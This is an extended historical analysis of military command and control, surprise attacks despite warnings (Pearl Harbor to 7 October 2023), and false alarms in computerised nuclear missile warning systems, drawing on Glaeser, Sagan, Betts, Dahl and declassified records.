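The tape shows that the civilians knew the procedure, discussed it and let it go ahead, contrary to some early accounts in which the Navy hunted submarines largely on its own initiative. But the civilians did not know how the procedure would work aboard the submarines. Washington sent Moscow a notice, since declassified, that American ships would drop four or five harmless explosive signals and that submarines should then surface on an easterly course. The notice very probably never reached the submarine captains, who could not receive radio messages while deeply submerged. The captains also had strict orders never to let anyone force them to the surface. The Americans did not know that each of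 the four submarines in the area carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

On 27 October American destroyers found one of them, the B-59. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, reconstructs the encounter from earlier histories. American pursuit had kept the boat submerged for days, its batteries were almost flat, and crew members were fainting from the heat. The practice charges damaged the hull fittings, and the crew had no reason to think the charges were signals. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, eventually had to surface. According to the crew, an American aircraft then fired its machine guns, and Savitsky ordered an emergency dive and told his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine group, happened to be on board and talked him out of it.

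This story depends on what crew members remembered decades later, and they disagree about whether Savitsky gave the order before or after the boat surfaced. Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on the Soviet Union, warned in *A New Look at the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Garthoff, Poole and Barlow, 1992) that Russian memoirs of the crisis, like American ones, are selective and sometimes wrong. It remains uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing. The nuclear torpedo and the missing notice are much less in doubt. Kennedy knew of neither when he approved the procedure, and he never learned of them.

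### The U-2 over Siberia

Also on 27 October, a U-2 took off from Alaska for the North Pole to collect air samples that might contain traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The mission had been scheduled before the crisis and had nothing to do with Cuba. Kennedy had not ordered a flight over the Soviet Union and would have forbidden one, but neither he nor McNamara had asked for a list of routine missions near its borders.

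The northern lights prevented the pilot, Charles Maultsby, from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over eastern Siberia on his way back. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to escort him once he left Soviet airspace. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because Washington had ordered a higher alert level, which required their squadrons to load them in place of conventional ones. The situation arose because a peacetime flight schedule had been left unchanged while a wartime loading rule was in effect. Maultsby got back safely, and the Soviet and American fighters never met.

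McNamara heard about the flight early in the afternoon, and Kennedy soon afterwards. "There is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said, in the version Glaeser quotes. No one had sent an order to cancel the flight, so the crew had not missed one. Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that Soviet forces could easily have taken the intruder for a nuclear bomber.

### Why control weakened

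Glaeser, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thinks that calling these episodes accidents hides how predictable they were. In barracks, soldiers follow regulations, deal mainly with people they know and look to the official chain of command for approval. Once a unit deploys in a crisis, the officers on the spot matter more to it than distant commanders. Its members begin to think about surviving and getting the job done as they understand it, and communications become less reliable. Glaeser argues that this loosens political control on both sides at once. Some loosening is necessary, because an enemy could paralyse a force that waited for the capital to order every move.

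In his account, the danger grew because each leader believed that the other still controlled his forces and so read local actions as deliberate. The best evidence concerns another U-2, which a Soviet missile battery shot down over Cuba on 27 October. The Soviet commander on the island had ordered his officers not to fire without his confirmation. He was ill and his deputies could not reach him, so after a sleepless night expecting an American invasion they gave the order themselves. Many of Kennedy's advisers took the shooting as Moscow's answer to the negotiations. Khrushchev was also surprised, and Garthoff and colleagues report that he at first assumed the Cubans had done it. His defence minister mildly rebuked the command in Cuba but did not formally reprimand the officers.

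Khrushchev's guess complicates the second half of Glaeser's argument, because he did not assume that every incident was ordered from the top. Kennedy also declined to retaliate for the shooting, even though he had little idea who had ordered it. Each leader believed that the other controlled his own forces, but not firmly enough to act on that belief that day.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, had offered a different explanation in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He started from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave little slack for correction. Sagan added organisational politics, arguing that units have their own interests, follow routines that made sense when written, and tend to hide mistakes instead of learning from them. The rival "high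 reliability" school holds that good leadership, training and backup systems can make even very dangerous work safe.

Sagan searched military records for cases that would test the two theories and found several that neither Kennedy nor McNamara seems to have known about. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on missiles normally used for tests, but on 26 October it launched another missile from the base on a test flight planned before the crisis. At Duluth, Minnesota, a guard shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was meant to make the force safer, but faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned it into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. There were also radar false alarms during those weeks.

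Sagan's explanation fits the Jupiters better than Glaeser's does, since the two firing rules already conflicted in peacetime but nobody noticed until the crisis. Glaeser's explanation fits the B-59, where isolation and exhaustion changed what a signal meant to the crew. Both explanations apply to the Siberian flight, because a routine carried on unchanged while the units around it went on alert. Neither theory says that the commander on the spot is always the problem. Arkhipov and the pilots over Alaska acted with restraint when nobody in Moscow or Washington could have told them to. Glaeser also cites a missile officer on Okinawa who is said to have questioned a launch order, but this case rests mainly on one veteran's story, which others who served there have disputed.

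One remedy might be to replace such people with something that follows orders exactly. Glaeser remarks that military uses of AI move in this direction, with the drawback that they depend on algorithms derived from past experience.

### The case for close management, and its price

Kennedy's admirers drew nearly the opposite lesson. His aide Arthur Schlesinger praised the handling of the crisis as "so matchlessly calibrated", and political scientists later turned its methods into general principles of crisis management, such as controlling military moves in detail and slowing events down to give the opponent time to think. Several of Kennedy's interventions do look wise. He made the Chiefs repeat the Jupiter order, delayed the first boardings, and on 27 October postponed any strike on Soviet missile batteries until Khrushchev had time to answer his latest proposal.

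The most important civilian decision, however, was Kennedy's choice of a blockade over the surprise air attack and subsequent invasion that the service chiefs favoured. Walter Poole, a historian for the Joint Chiefs, reports the chiefs' position in Garthoff and colleagues. He relies on his own notes from meeting transcripts that the government later burned, so nobody can now check the notes against them. In mid-October, American intelligence counted less than a quarter of the roughly 42,000 Soviet troops in Cuba and knew almost nothing of their tactical nuclear weapons. An invading force would have faced both. The blockade avoided this surprise about the adversary, which no amount of supervision at sea could have prevented.

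The peaceful outcome is weak evidence that ExComm managed the crisis well. American military superiority might have made war unlikely whatever ExComm did, as Eliot Cohen argued in the 1980s in "Why We Should Stop Studying the Cuban Missile Crisis". Luck may also have contributed, as Sagan's cases suggest. The safeguards held every time, but in some of the cases they held because of one person's judgement at the last moment.

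The civilians who had the final choice were also less uniformly cautious than some of them remembered, and they might have chosen war. McNamara later described himself as Kennedy's main ally in avoiding war. History News Network's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On* quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan, who calls this recollection self-serving because, after the first two days, McNamara increasingly favoured bombing the missile sites and then invading.

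Close supervision also caused delays. Bouchard reports that Admiral Robert Dennison, who commanded in the Atlantic, complained that the White House would "gum up" his command circuits when it came on the radio, and that he had to order Washington stations off them. Kennedy often wanted to delay boarding a freighter, but a jammed circuit could also have delayed a warning or an order to stop.

The burden on the leaders themselves may have been the greater problem. Bouchard finds that ExComm dissected military options "in incredible detail" but rarely planned beyond the next step. By 27 October it still had no agreed idea of what Kennedy would do if Khrushchev refused. *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* opens with the members puzzling over two letters from Khrushchev with different terms, and that day they also had to deal with a pilot lost over Siberia and another shot down over Cuba. Their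 attention was also uneven. They debated whether to stop an East German passenger ship but did not look at routine flights near the Soviet border.

Fewer questions might have served them better, for example which scheduled missions would continue during the crisis and what each alert level would change. Bouchard blames much of the friction on a lack of preparation and does not object to civilians controlling operations as such. McNamara and his assistants had never worked out with the armed forces how direct control from Washington would operate, so officers experienced it as a sudden intrusion, and some of the civilians giving the orders did not know how to talk on a military radio net.

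## Why leaders are surprised by attacks they were warned of

Attacks often surprise governments for reasons other than a lack of information. In several well-known cases, someone in the government's own agencies had evidence that the attack was coming and had warned of it in writing. These cases differ from the American undercount of Soviet troops in Cuba in 1962, which happened because American intelligence had not found most of the troops.

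*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes warning as a chain in which agencies collect information, analysts interpret it, and decision-makers choose whether to act on it. A government can fail to collect the right information, collect it but misread it, or do too little or nothing in response to an accurate warning. Surprise attacks usually involve more than one of these failures, but each failure needs a different remedy.

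### Noise, judgement and specific intelligence

The classic account is *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation. She distinguished signals, which point to what the enemy will actually do, from noise, the larger mass of evidence that points elsewhere. In 1941 the signals were scattered across several American agencies. Bureaucratic routine slowed some, secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them, and nobody at the centre put them together. Signals are easy to pick out after an attack, when everyone knows which danger was real, but before Pearl Harbor American analysts also had credible evidence for a Japanese move south or into Siberia. In the foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations", meaning that officials prepare for the dangers they are used to.

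Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that major intelligence failures come mostly from leaders' psychology, not from scattered information. He held that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and that reorganising government agencies cannot remove the ambiguity that lets them do so. For example, a state massing troops may be exercising, bluffing or preparing to attack, and may not yet have decided which.

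Betts also thought that the usual remedies create new problems. An army that always assumed the worst would be on constant alert, which is expensive and might frighten a neighbour into attacking. A devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, tends to become a ritual that everyone discounts. Analysts who warn on weaker evidence miss fewer attacks, but because attacks are rare, most of the extra warnings are false alarms. After several false alarms, leaders are less likely to believe the next warning.

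In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl found that general warnings are common but rarely prompt action. He disputed the idea that the right warnings usually exist but get lost, and argued that governments stop attacks when they have precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders who are receptive to it. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly objected that Dahl compares military attacks with terrorist ones without asking who received the intelligence. Military commanders are used to acting under uncertainty, so they may need less precision than a civilian agency does. Receptiveness is also hard to establish, because it is tempting to call leaders receptive only after they have acted.

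### Pearl Harbor, 1941

By the end of November 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt expected Japan to attack somewhere within days. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cipher, and Japanese troopships were moving south. On 27 November the Army and the Navy each warned their Pacific commanders that war might be close. The Navy's message named the Philippines, the Thai and Malay coast and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii.

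Washington did have one clue about Hawaii. In October, Army codebreakers had translated a request from Tokyo for its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of Pearl Harbor, but nobody forwarded it to the commanders there. General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, thought the warning he received was mainly about sabotage. He parked his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them, which also made them easy to bomb, and told Washington what he had done. Henry Stimson, the civilian secretary of war, initialled the report, but nobody pointed out that Short had prepared for the wrong danger, so Roosevelt's government did not realise that its own forces were unprepared for the attack.

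On the morning of 7 December, an Army radar crew picked up a large formation of aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell. The inexperienced officer on duty was expecting American bombers from California and told the crew not to worry about it.

The scattered pieces Wohlstetter described are all visible in the Pearl Harbor case. But Dahl, as Air University Press summarises him, concluded that the commanders lacked tactical intelligence and also reacted poorly to what they had. He seems to be right on the first point. Nobody in Washington had a report that Japanese carriers were heading for Hawaii, and the Navy could not read most of Japan's main naval code in 1941. After the war, codebreakers went back to the old intercepts in American files and found clues to the carriers' preparations.

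Another clue was that Japan's carriers had stopped using their radios, but American analysts misinterpreted the silence. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) built a model that updates the probability of each possible attack as evidence arrives, and found that the silence carried considerable information. Even so, the probability of any particular attack stayed fairly low. They argue that the possible damage was large enough to make such an estimate useful to decision-makers.

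### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies build up for weeks. Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to hit airfields deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis still call this assumption "the conception". It came from good sources and had probably been correct until late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons.

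In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a raised alert that lasted into August. By most accounts it cost at least ten million dollars, and no attack came. Zeira's standing rose, and in the autumn his superiors were more willing to accept his judgement. Some historians think that Sadat had intended to attack in May and then postponed. If so, the warning was accurate, but Israel's leaders had no way to tell it from a false alarm.

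Evidence of a coming attack accumulated in the two weeks before the October 1973 war. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. A junior Israeli intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that Egypt's exercise along the Suez Canal was a cover for war, but his superior did not forward them. The Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, continued to rate war as improbable, and ministers received that estimate.

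They also took comfort in the lack of alarming reports from listening devices that Israel had planted to warn of an Egyptian attack. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, Zeira had not switched the devices on, but let Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, believe that he had.

In the early hours of 6 October an Egyptian informant told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come that day. Meir believed the warning. She approved a large call-up of reserves but refused Elazar's request to strike first, because she feared the United States would blame Israel for the war. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, before most reservists had reached the front. Both of Dahl's conditions held that morning, but an army of reservists needs much longer than ten hours to get ready.

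After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to argue against the agency's own estimates. Richard Betts soon called this remedy, among others, a mixed blessing.

### Ukraine, February 2022

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments had accurate intelligence and tried hard to convince others of it. From the autumn of 2021 American officials briefed their allies on a Russian plan for a full-scale invasion, and in December they let newspapers publish an estimate that it might involve 175,000 troops. In January the director of the CIA, William Burns, flew to Kyiv. According to The Washington Post's reconstruction, he told President Volodymyr Zelensky that Russian airborne troops planned to seize the airport at Hostomel, near the capital, where they did land on the first day of the invasion.

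French and German officials had seen the same troops on the border, but many of them doubted that Vladimir Putin would use them. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde afterwards that his country's services had thought the conquest of Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. They had judged Russia's interests sensibly but wrongly predicted what Putin would do. Many Europeans also doubted the American warnings because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

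In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Zelensky complained in public that talk of war was causing panic, and he did not call up reservists until two days before the attack. In an interview that August, he said that preparing openly would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month from October 2021. It is unclear how much he held back because he disbelieved the warnings and how much because he thought Ukraine could not afford to act on them openly. His generals did move aircraft and air-defence batteries shortly before the invasion, which probably saved many of these weapons from destruction.

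This is awkward for Dahl's argument, because the intelligence was about as precise as a government ever gets and still had only a partial effect. The warning gave Western governments time to deliver anti-tank weapons and agree on sanctions. However, the same American agencies that foresaw the attack also expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had counted Russian units well enough, but satellites could not measure how well those units would fight or how hard the Ukrainians would resist.

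### Israel, 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, about 5,600 attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, broke into southern Israel. They killed more than 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and kidnapped 251.

Israeli intelligence had held parts of Hamas's plan for years. The chief of staff has asked Roni Numa, a retired general, to find out how the military handled it. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports from his preliminary findings that information about a scheme to break through the defences around Gaza arrived in 2016 and 2017. In May 2022 military intelligence obtained a detailed version of about 40 pages and code-named it "Jericho Wall". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a plan for Hamas to attack on a sabbath or a Jewish holiday, use drones to knock out cameras and communications,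 and then overrun villages and bases.

The heads of military intelligence and Southern Command saw the document that month but did not know whether it was a concrete plan or one Hamas officer's ideas, according to Israel National News. In July, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, told senior officers that such an invasion was the gravest threat they faced. Most of them read the document as a guide to the kind of force Hamas hoped to build one day. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that the Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and did nothing further. A Southern Command summary that November covered it in one of about sixty pages and described it as a raid. The command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing the border at six to eight points. In the actual attack, Hamas crossed at more than 60, according to *Israeli military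 admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025).

Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says that nobody told him about the plan until after the war began. Some of the senior officers who reviewed it in the year before the war did not know that its core dated from 2018. Knowing this might have persuaded them that Hamas was serious. Accounts conflict about what the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, knew. Ynetnews reports that the plan came to his attention in 2018. Netanyahu has published his own 55-page account, which Ronen Bergman and Yuval Robovitz (2026) dispute on this and many other points in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth.

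Junior staff gave the clearest warnings. Young women conscripts who watched the border cameras reported fighters practising attacks on mock villages and a mock tank. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, wrote that Hamas was preparing "for the real thing". When "V.", an analyst in the same unit, sent warnings, a lieutenant colonel replied that they sounded imaginary. The domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had a source in Gaza who named the week after Yom Kippur, but his handlers' managers decided they would hear more if the report were true. Hanauer and Connell also repeat Israeli press reports that Egypt's intelligence chief warned Netanyahu personally, which Netanyahu's office has denied.

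Devil's advocacy did not help. In September the military set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas, but at the end of the month the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, did not want escalation.

In the last hours, the evidence became more specific but was still unclear. Hamas members activated 45 Israeli SIM cards between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. The Shin Bet dismissed this because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier, according to the agency's own findings as reported by Michigan Public (2025). Halevi consulted his commanders during the night, and they decided the activity was probably an exercise and changed nothing at the border. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, word reached the offices of political leaders overnight, but nobody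 woke the leaders, so they could not respond.

Hamas began the attack by disabling the sensors, much as the captured plan had described. Ynetnews' *IDF probe*, on the inquiry into the fall of one border outpost, reports that Hamas struck the sector's intelligence-gathering systems and disabled equipment that could have given the defenders a large advantage. The soldiers there had trained for disturbances at the fence but never for a large raid.

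In a summary of its inquiries given to NPR in February 2025, the Israeli military blamed the surprise of October 7, 2023 on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas. A later committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman concluded that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise, according to Israel National News. The committee's conclusion is broadly convincing but slightly overstated, because there were also gaps in intelligence. Hamas came close to launching the same attack in the spring of both 2022 and 2023, and neither military intelligence nor the Shin Bet noticed at the time. Unit 8200 had also cut its Gaza staff in 2021.

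Civilians made some of the decisions that mattered. The first cause Hanauer and Connell give is the government's decision to prioritise Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and the West Bank, which drew intelligence resources away from Gaza. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025) criticised the National Security Council, the prime minister's advisory staff, for not submitting a national security concept to the security cabinet for decision. Ministers had never formally examined the assumptions behind the army's defence of the border. But the Comptroller said his report did not replace a full audit, and the military's inquiries had no authority over politicians.

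The military inquiries are not fully independent either. Turgeman's committee found that many of the military's investigators lacked expertise and looked too narrowly at particular hours, according to Ynetnews. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded* (2026) reports that the military closed its inquiries on 4 October 2026 and gave V. a certificate of appreciation. Numa's full findings were still unpublished that month. Oren Solomon, a reserve general, told an Israeli radio station that they were being held back because they would embarrass powerful people, Srugim reported. He named, among others, the present chief of staff, who appointed Numa and had commanded Southern Command when the first version of the plan arrived. Solomon made the accusation before an election, but the conflict of interest is real. In November 2026 the Israeli parliament voted 65 to 50, in a preliminary reading,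 for a state commission with power to summon witnesses. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) notes that the bill needs three more readings.

Of the three theories, Betts's fits 2023 best, because specialists gave senior officers a correct interpretation and the officers rejected it. But hindsight makes the rejection look stranger than it was, and nobody has counted the captured plans that officers rightly ignored. *Early Warning Revisited*, an article on the Israeli military's website, observes that scholars for decades worked mainly from cases in which warning had failed.

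### What better data processing could change

Software helps most when an agency already holds the evidence but cannot process it in time. Faster codebreaking might have turned the unread Japanese naval messages of 1941 into a warning. Machine translation and image recognition do similar work today, and would have let Unit 8200 cover more of Gaza with the staff it had left. Better processing cannot reveal a conversation that nobody intercepted or a decision that an enemy leader has not yet made.

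Software could also reduce some failures of interpretation that occur partly because related reports are scattered, as Wohlstetter described. Computers are good at bringing such reports together. A decent search tool might have shown the officers who read the plan in 2022 that an earlier version had arrived in 2018. It could also have put the camera operators' reports beside Unit 8200's intercepts of the same exercises.

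The Shin Bet compared the SIM card activations with the previous year's, much as a program that looks for departures from past patterns would have done, and found nothing unusual. Hamas had rehearsed so often that preparing for an attack looked normal. A program trained on those years would probably have treated the preparations as normal too, and a commander might have trusted it more than the officers because it seemed to have no preconceptions. The analysts who got it right in 1973 and 2023 did so by asking what the enemy was practising for. A language model could generate that question too, but somebody senior would still have to take the answer seriously.

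Failures to act are the hardest to fix with technology. A system could have sent the Jericho Wall file to Halevi automatically or woken a minister at three in the morning, but Zelensky would still have had to decide whether acting on an accurate warning was worth seven billion dollars a month.

The 2023 case is strong evidence against relying on sensors and software alone, because Israel had one of the most heavily monitored borders in the world. The cameras had worked well for months, and the people watching them had understood what they saw. But the military had come to treat the technology as a reason to use fewer people, and it kept only a few companies on the border that holiday morning. According to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, Numa said he was shocked that serious officers believed a speech-to-text program could replace listeners who knew Arabic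 and the culture behind it. A transcript may lose the tone or allusion that lets an experienced listener judge whether the speaker is boasting.

The sensors also failed together, when they were most needed, because the enemy had studied them. Soldiers in reserve behind the fence would have been useful even if every camera failed. Headquarters could have treated the sudden loss of its cameras as evidence of an attack, but only if somebody had decided beforehand how to interpret such a loss.

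## Computerised early warning and false alarms

Israel's commanders in 2023 had no agreed rule for interpreting the sudden loss of their cameras. Governments that fear a nuclear missile attack have written detailed rules for interpreting warnings, because nobody could work them out in the half hour a missile takes to arrive. Computers have processed the sensor data in missile warning systems for decades, and their false alarms show how staffs and leaders behave when a computer wrongly reports an attack.

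### From the satellite to the president

After a run of false alarms in May and June 1980, the chairman of the US Senate's armed services committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes each step by which warning of a launch reaches the president. Satellites look for the heat of a burning rocket motor and compare it with earlier recordings of Soviet missiles. Minutes later, ground radars should detect the moving missile itself. Because satellites and radars detect different physical effects, a heat source that misleads a satellite is unlikely to mislead a radar as well. The United States has since replaced most of the hardware but still pairs satellites with radars.

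In 1980 most of the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three command posts: one at the Pentagon, a reserve post in Maryland, and one at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest radars also sent data directly to those posts.

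Officers at the four posts then conferred by telephone. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" whenever a detection needed explaining. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and crews began preparing aircraft to escape. Only a "missile attack conference" included the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They held four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

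A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to travel between the Soviet Union and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast took much less. Detecting the missile, assessing the threat and finding the president used up part of that time. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the president would have three to seven minutes (reprinted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). A president would therefore have heard a short judgement, such as "high confidence", and a few options, with no time to examine the data behind them.

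Soviet leaders were no better off. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, partly declassified in 2015, estimates that they would have had at most ten minutes to confer, agree and issue orders, possibly while moving to a bunker. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II missiles that NATO began deploying in West Germany in late 1983 cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources gave the missile a range of 2,500 kilometres, but the American figure was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow.

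One response to such short warning is predelegation, which gives commanders authority in advance to use weapons in stated circumstances. The board thought that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, might have been hinting at this in articles he published while three ailing party leaders succeeded one another. The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, which would have let a few officers in a bunker launch the missiles if they could not reach the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding.

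### Why one alarm is weak evidence

How much a leader should believe an alarm depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks occur at all, before any particular warning is taken into account. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, combines the two. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that on each occasion when the system might raise an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack. Then:

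P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack. If a million occasions included 100 attacks, the system would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9%, would be real.

The effect of further evidence is easier to follow in odds. An alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as without one (0.99 divided by 0.001), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 10. A second alarm from an independent sensor multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 98 to 1, or 99%. But if the second screen takes its data from the same faulty computer as the first, it would show missiles whether or not there were any, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at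 9%.

Real systems lie somewhere in between. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms came from a fault that also set off the second, two alarms would raise the probability only to about 49%. If the second sensor is independent and working but shows nothing, the probability falls from 9% to about 0.1%.

The estimated chance of an attack before an alarm matters as much as the sensors. If that chance is 1 in 100, as a leader might believe at the height of a crisis, a single alarm raises it to 91%. The same display that officers would dismiss in a quiet year could then look convincing. Whether the other side is likely to attack is a political judgement, and a president may know more about it than the duty officers, but the procedure brings the president in last.

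A 9% chance of nuclear attack is also far too high to ignore. It easily justifies sending bomber crews to their aircraft, which a commander can reverse in minutes, but it is nowhere near enough to justify a launch. Blum and Paté-Cornell made a similar point about Pearl Harbor.

### Test data and a faulty chip

In 1979, Colonel William Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon connected him to a threat assessment conference. A West Coast radar had indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land off Oregon. In a memorandum written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described how chilling it was to wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

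The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The rules required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but he held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom noted that the White House switchboard could have connected Carter at once, but Carter would have received only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

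On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Software for testing the computers was simulating an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

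Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a report attached to Odom's (1979) memorandum, *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none. Officers began to notice such contradictions within a minute. According to Brown, the threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the president, judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

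Other evidence is less reassuring. A later collection by the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. Gates writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates connects the call with the November alarm, but Scott Sagan says that alarm began at 8:50 a.m. Colorado time. The call better fits the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and filled the displays with twos, so Gates may have confused the incidents.

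In June, two submarine-launched missiles appeared on Strategic Air Command's display, and the count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews were on their way to start their engines. The crews shut the engines down when NORAD reported no sign of a launch, but the false numbers kept coming. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, the Pentagon's display once showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed. By then, the duty officers were convinced that the data were wrong. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew this, and the conference's standard procedures caused the Pacific command's airborne post to take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

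NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by continuously sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. A chip costing 46 cents had started replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. Because the chip was in the equipment that composed outgoing messages, NORAD's own screens stayed clear, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. On 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. A program installed to catch the fault missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

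Both incidents show why it matters whether alarms are independent. In November the command posts showed the same attack because they shared a source, so their agreement was no evidence that the attack was real. In June the displays disagreed because the chip was corrupting messages at random, and the disagreement helped officers recognise the fault. Both times, the strongest evidence against an attack was that sensors wired directly to the command posts detected nothing.

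In response, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer contained missile counts, and installed a screen showing what NORAD was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they were to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded after Carter had read it describes a permanently open telephone line between the posts. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a congressional audit, reports that NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, to keep simulated attacks off the live system.

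After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that the design put human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater agreed that people had corrected the machine and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Sagan was less confident, because officials could blame a cheap chip or a careless operator without asking why the design let one error spread so far. He also noted that the false alarms might have ended differently during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

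Such a test had taken place in March 1980. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included a launch whose possible landing area covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers ended their conference after five minutes, once they could see that the missiles were landing on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed during those five minutes, the sensors would have been detecting real missiles.

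Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite mistake, asking whether officers busy tracing stray data would have recognised a real attack that began a few minutes later. Brown likewise wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real warning. Israel's expensive alert of May 1973 had helped lead to that mistake.

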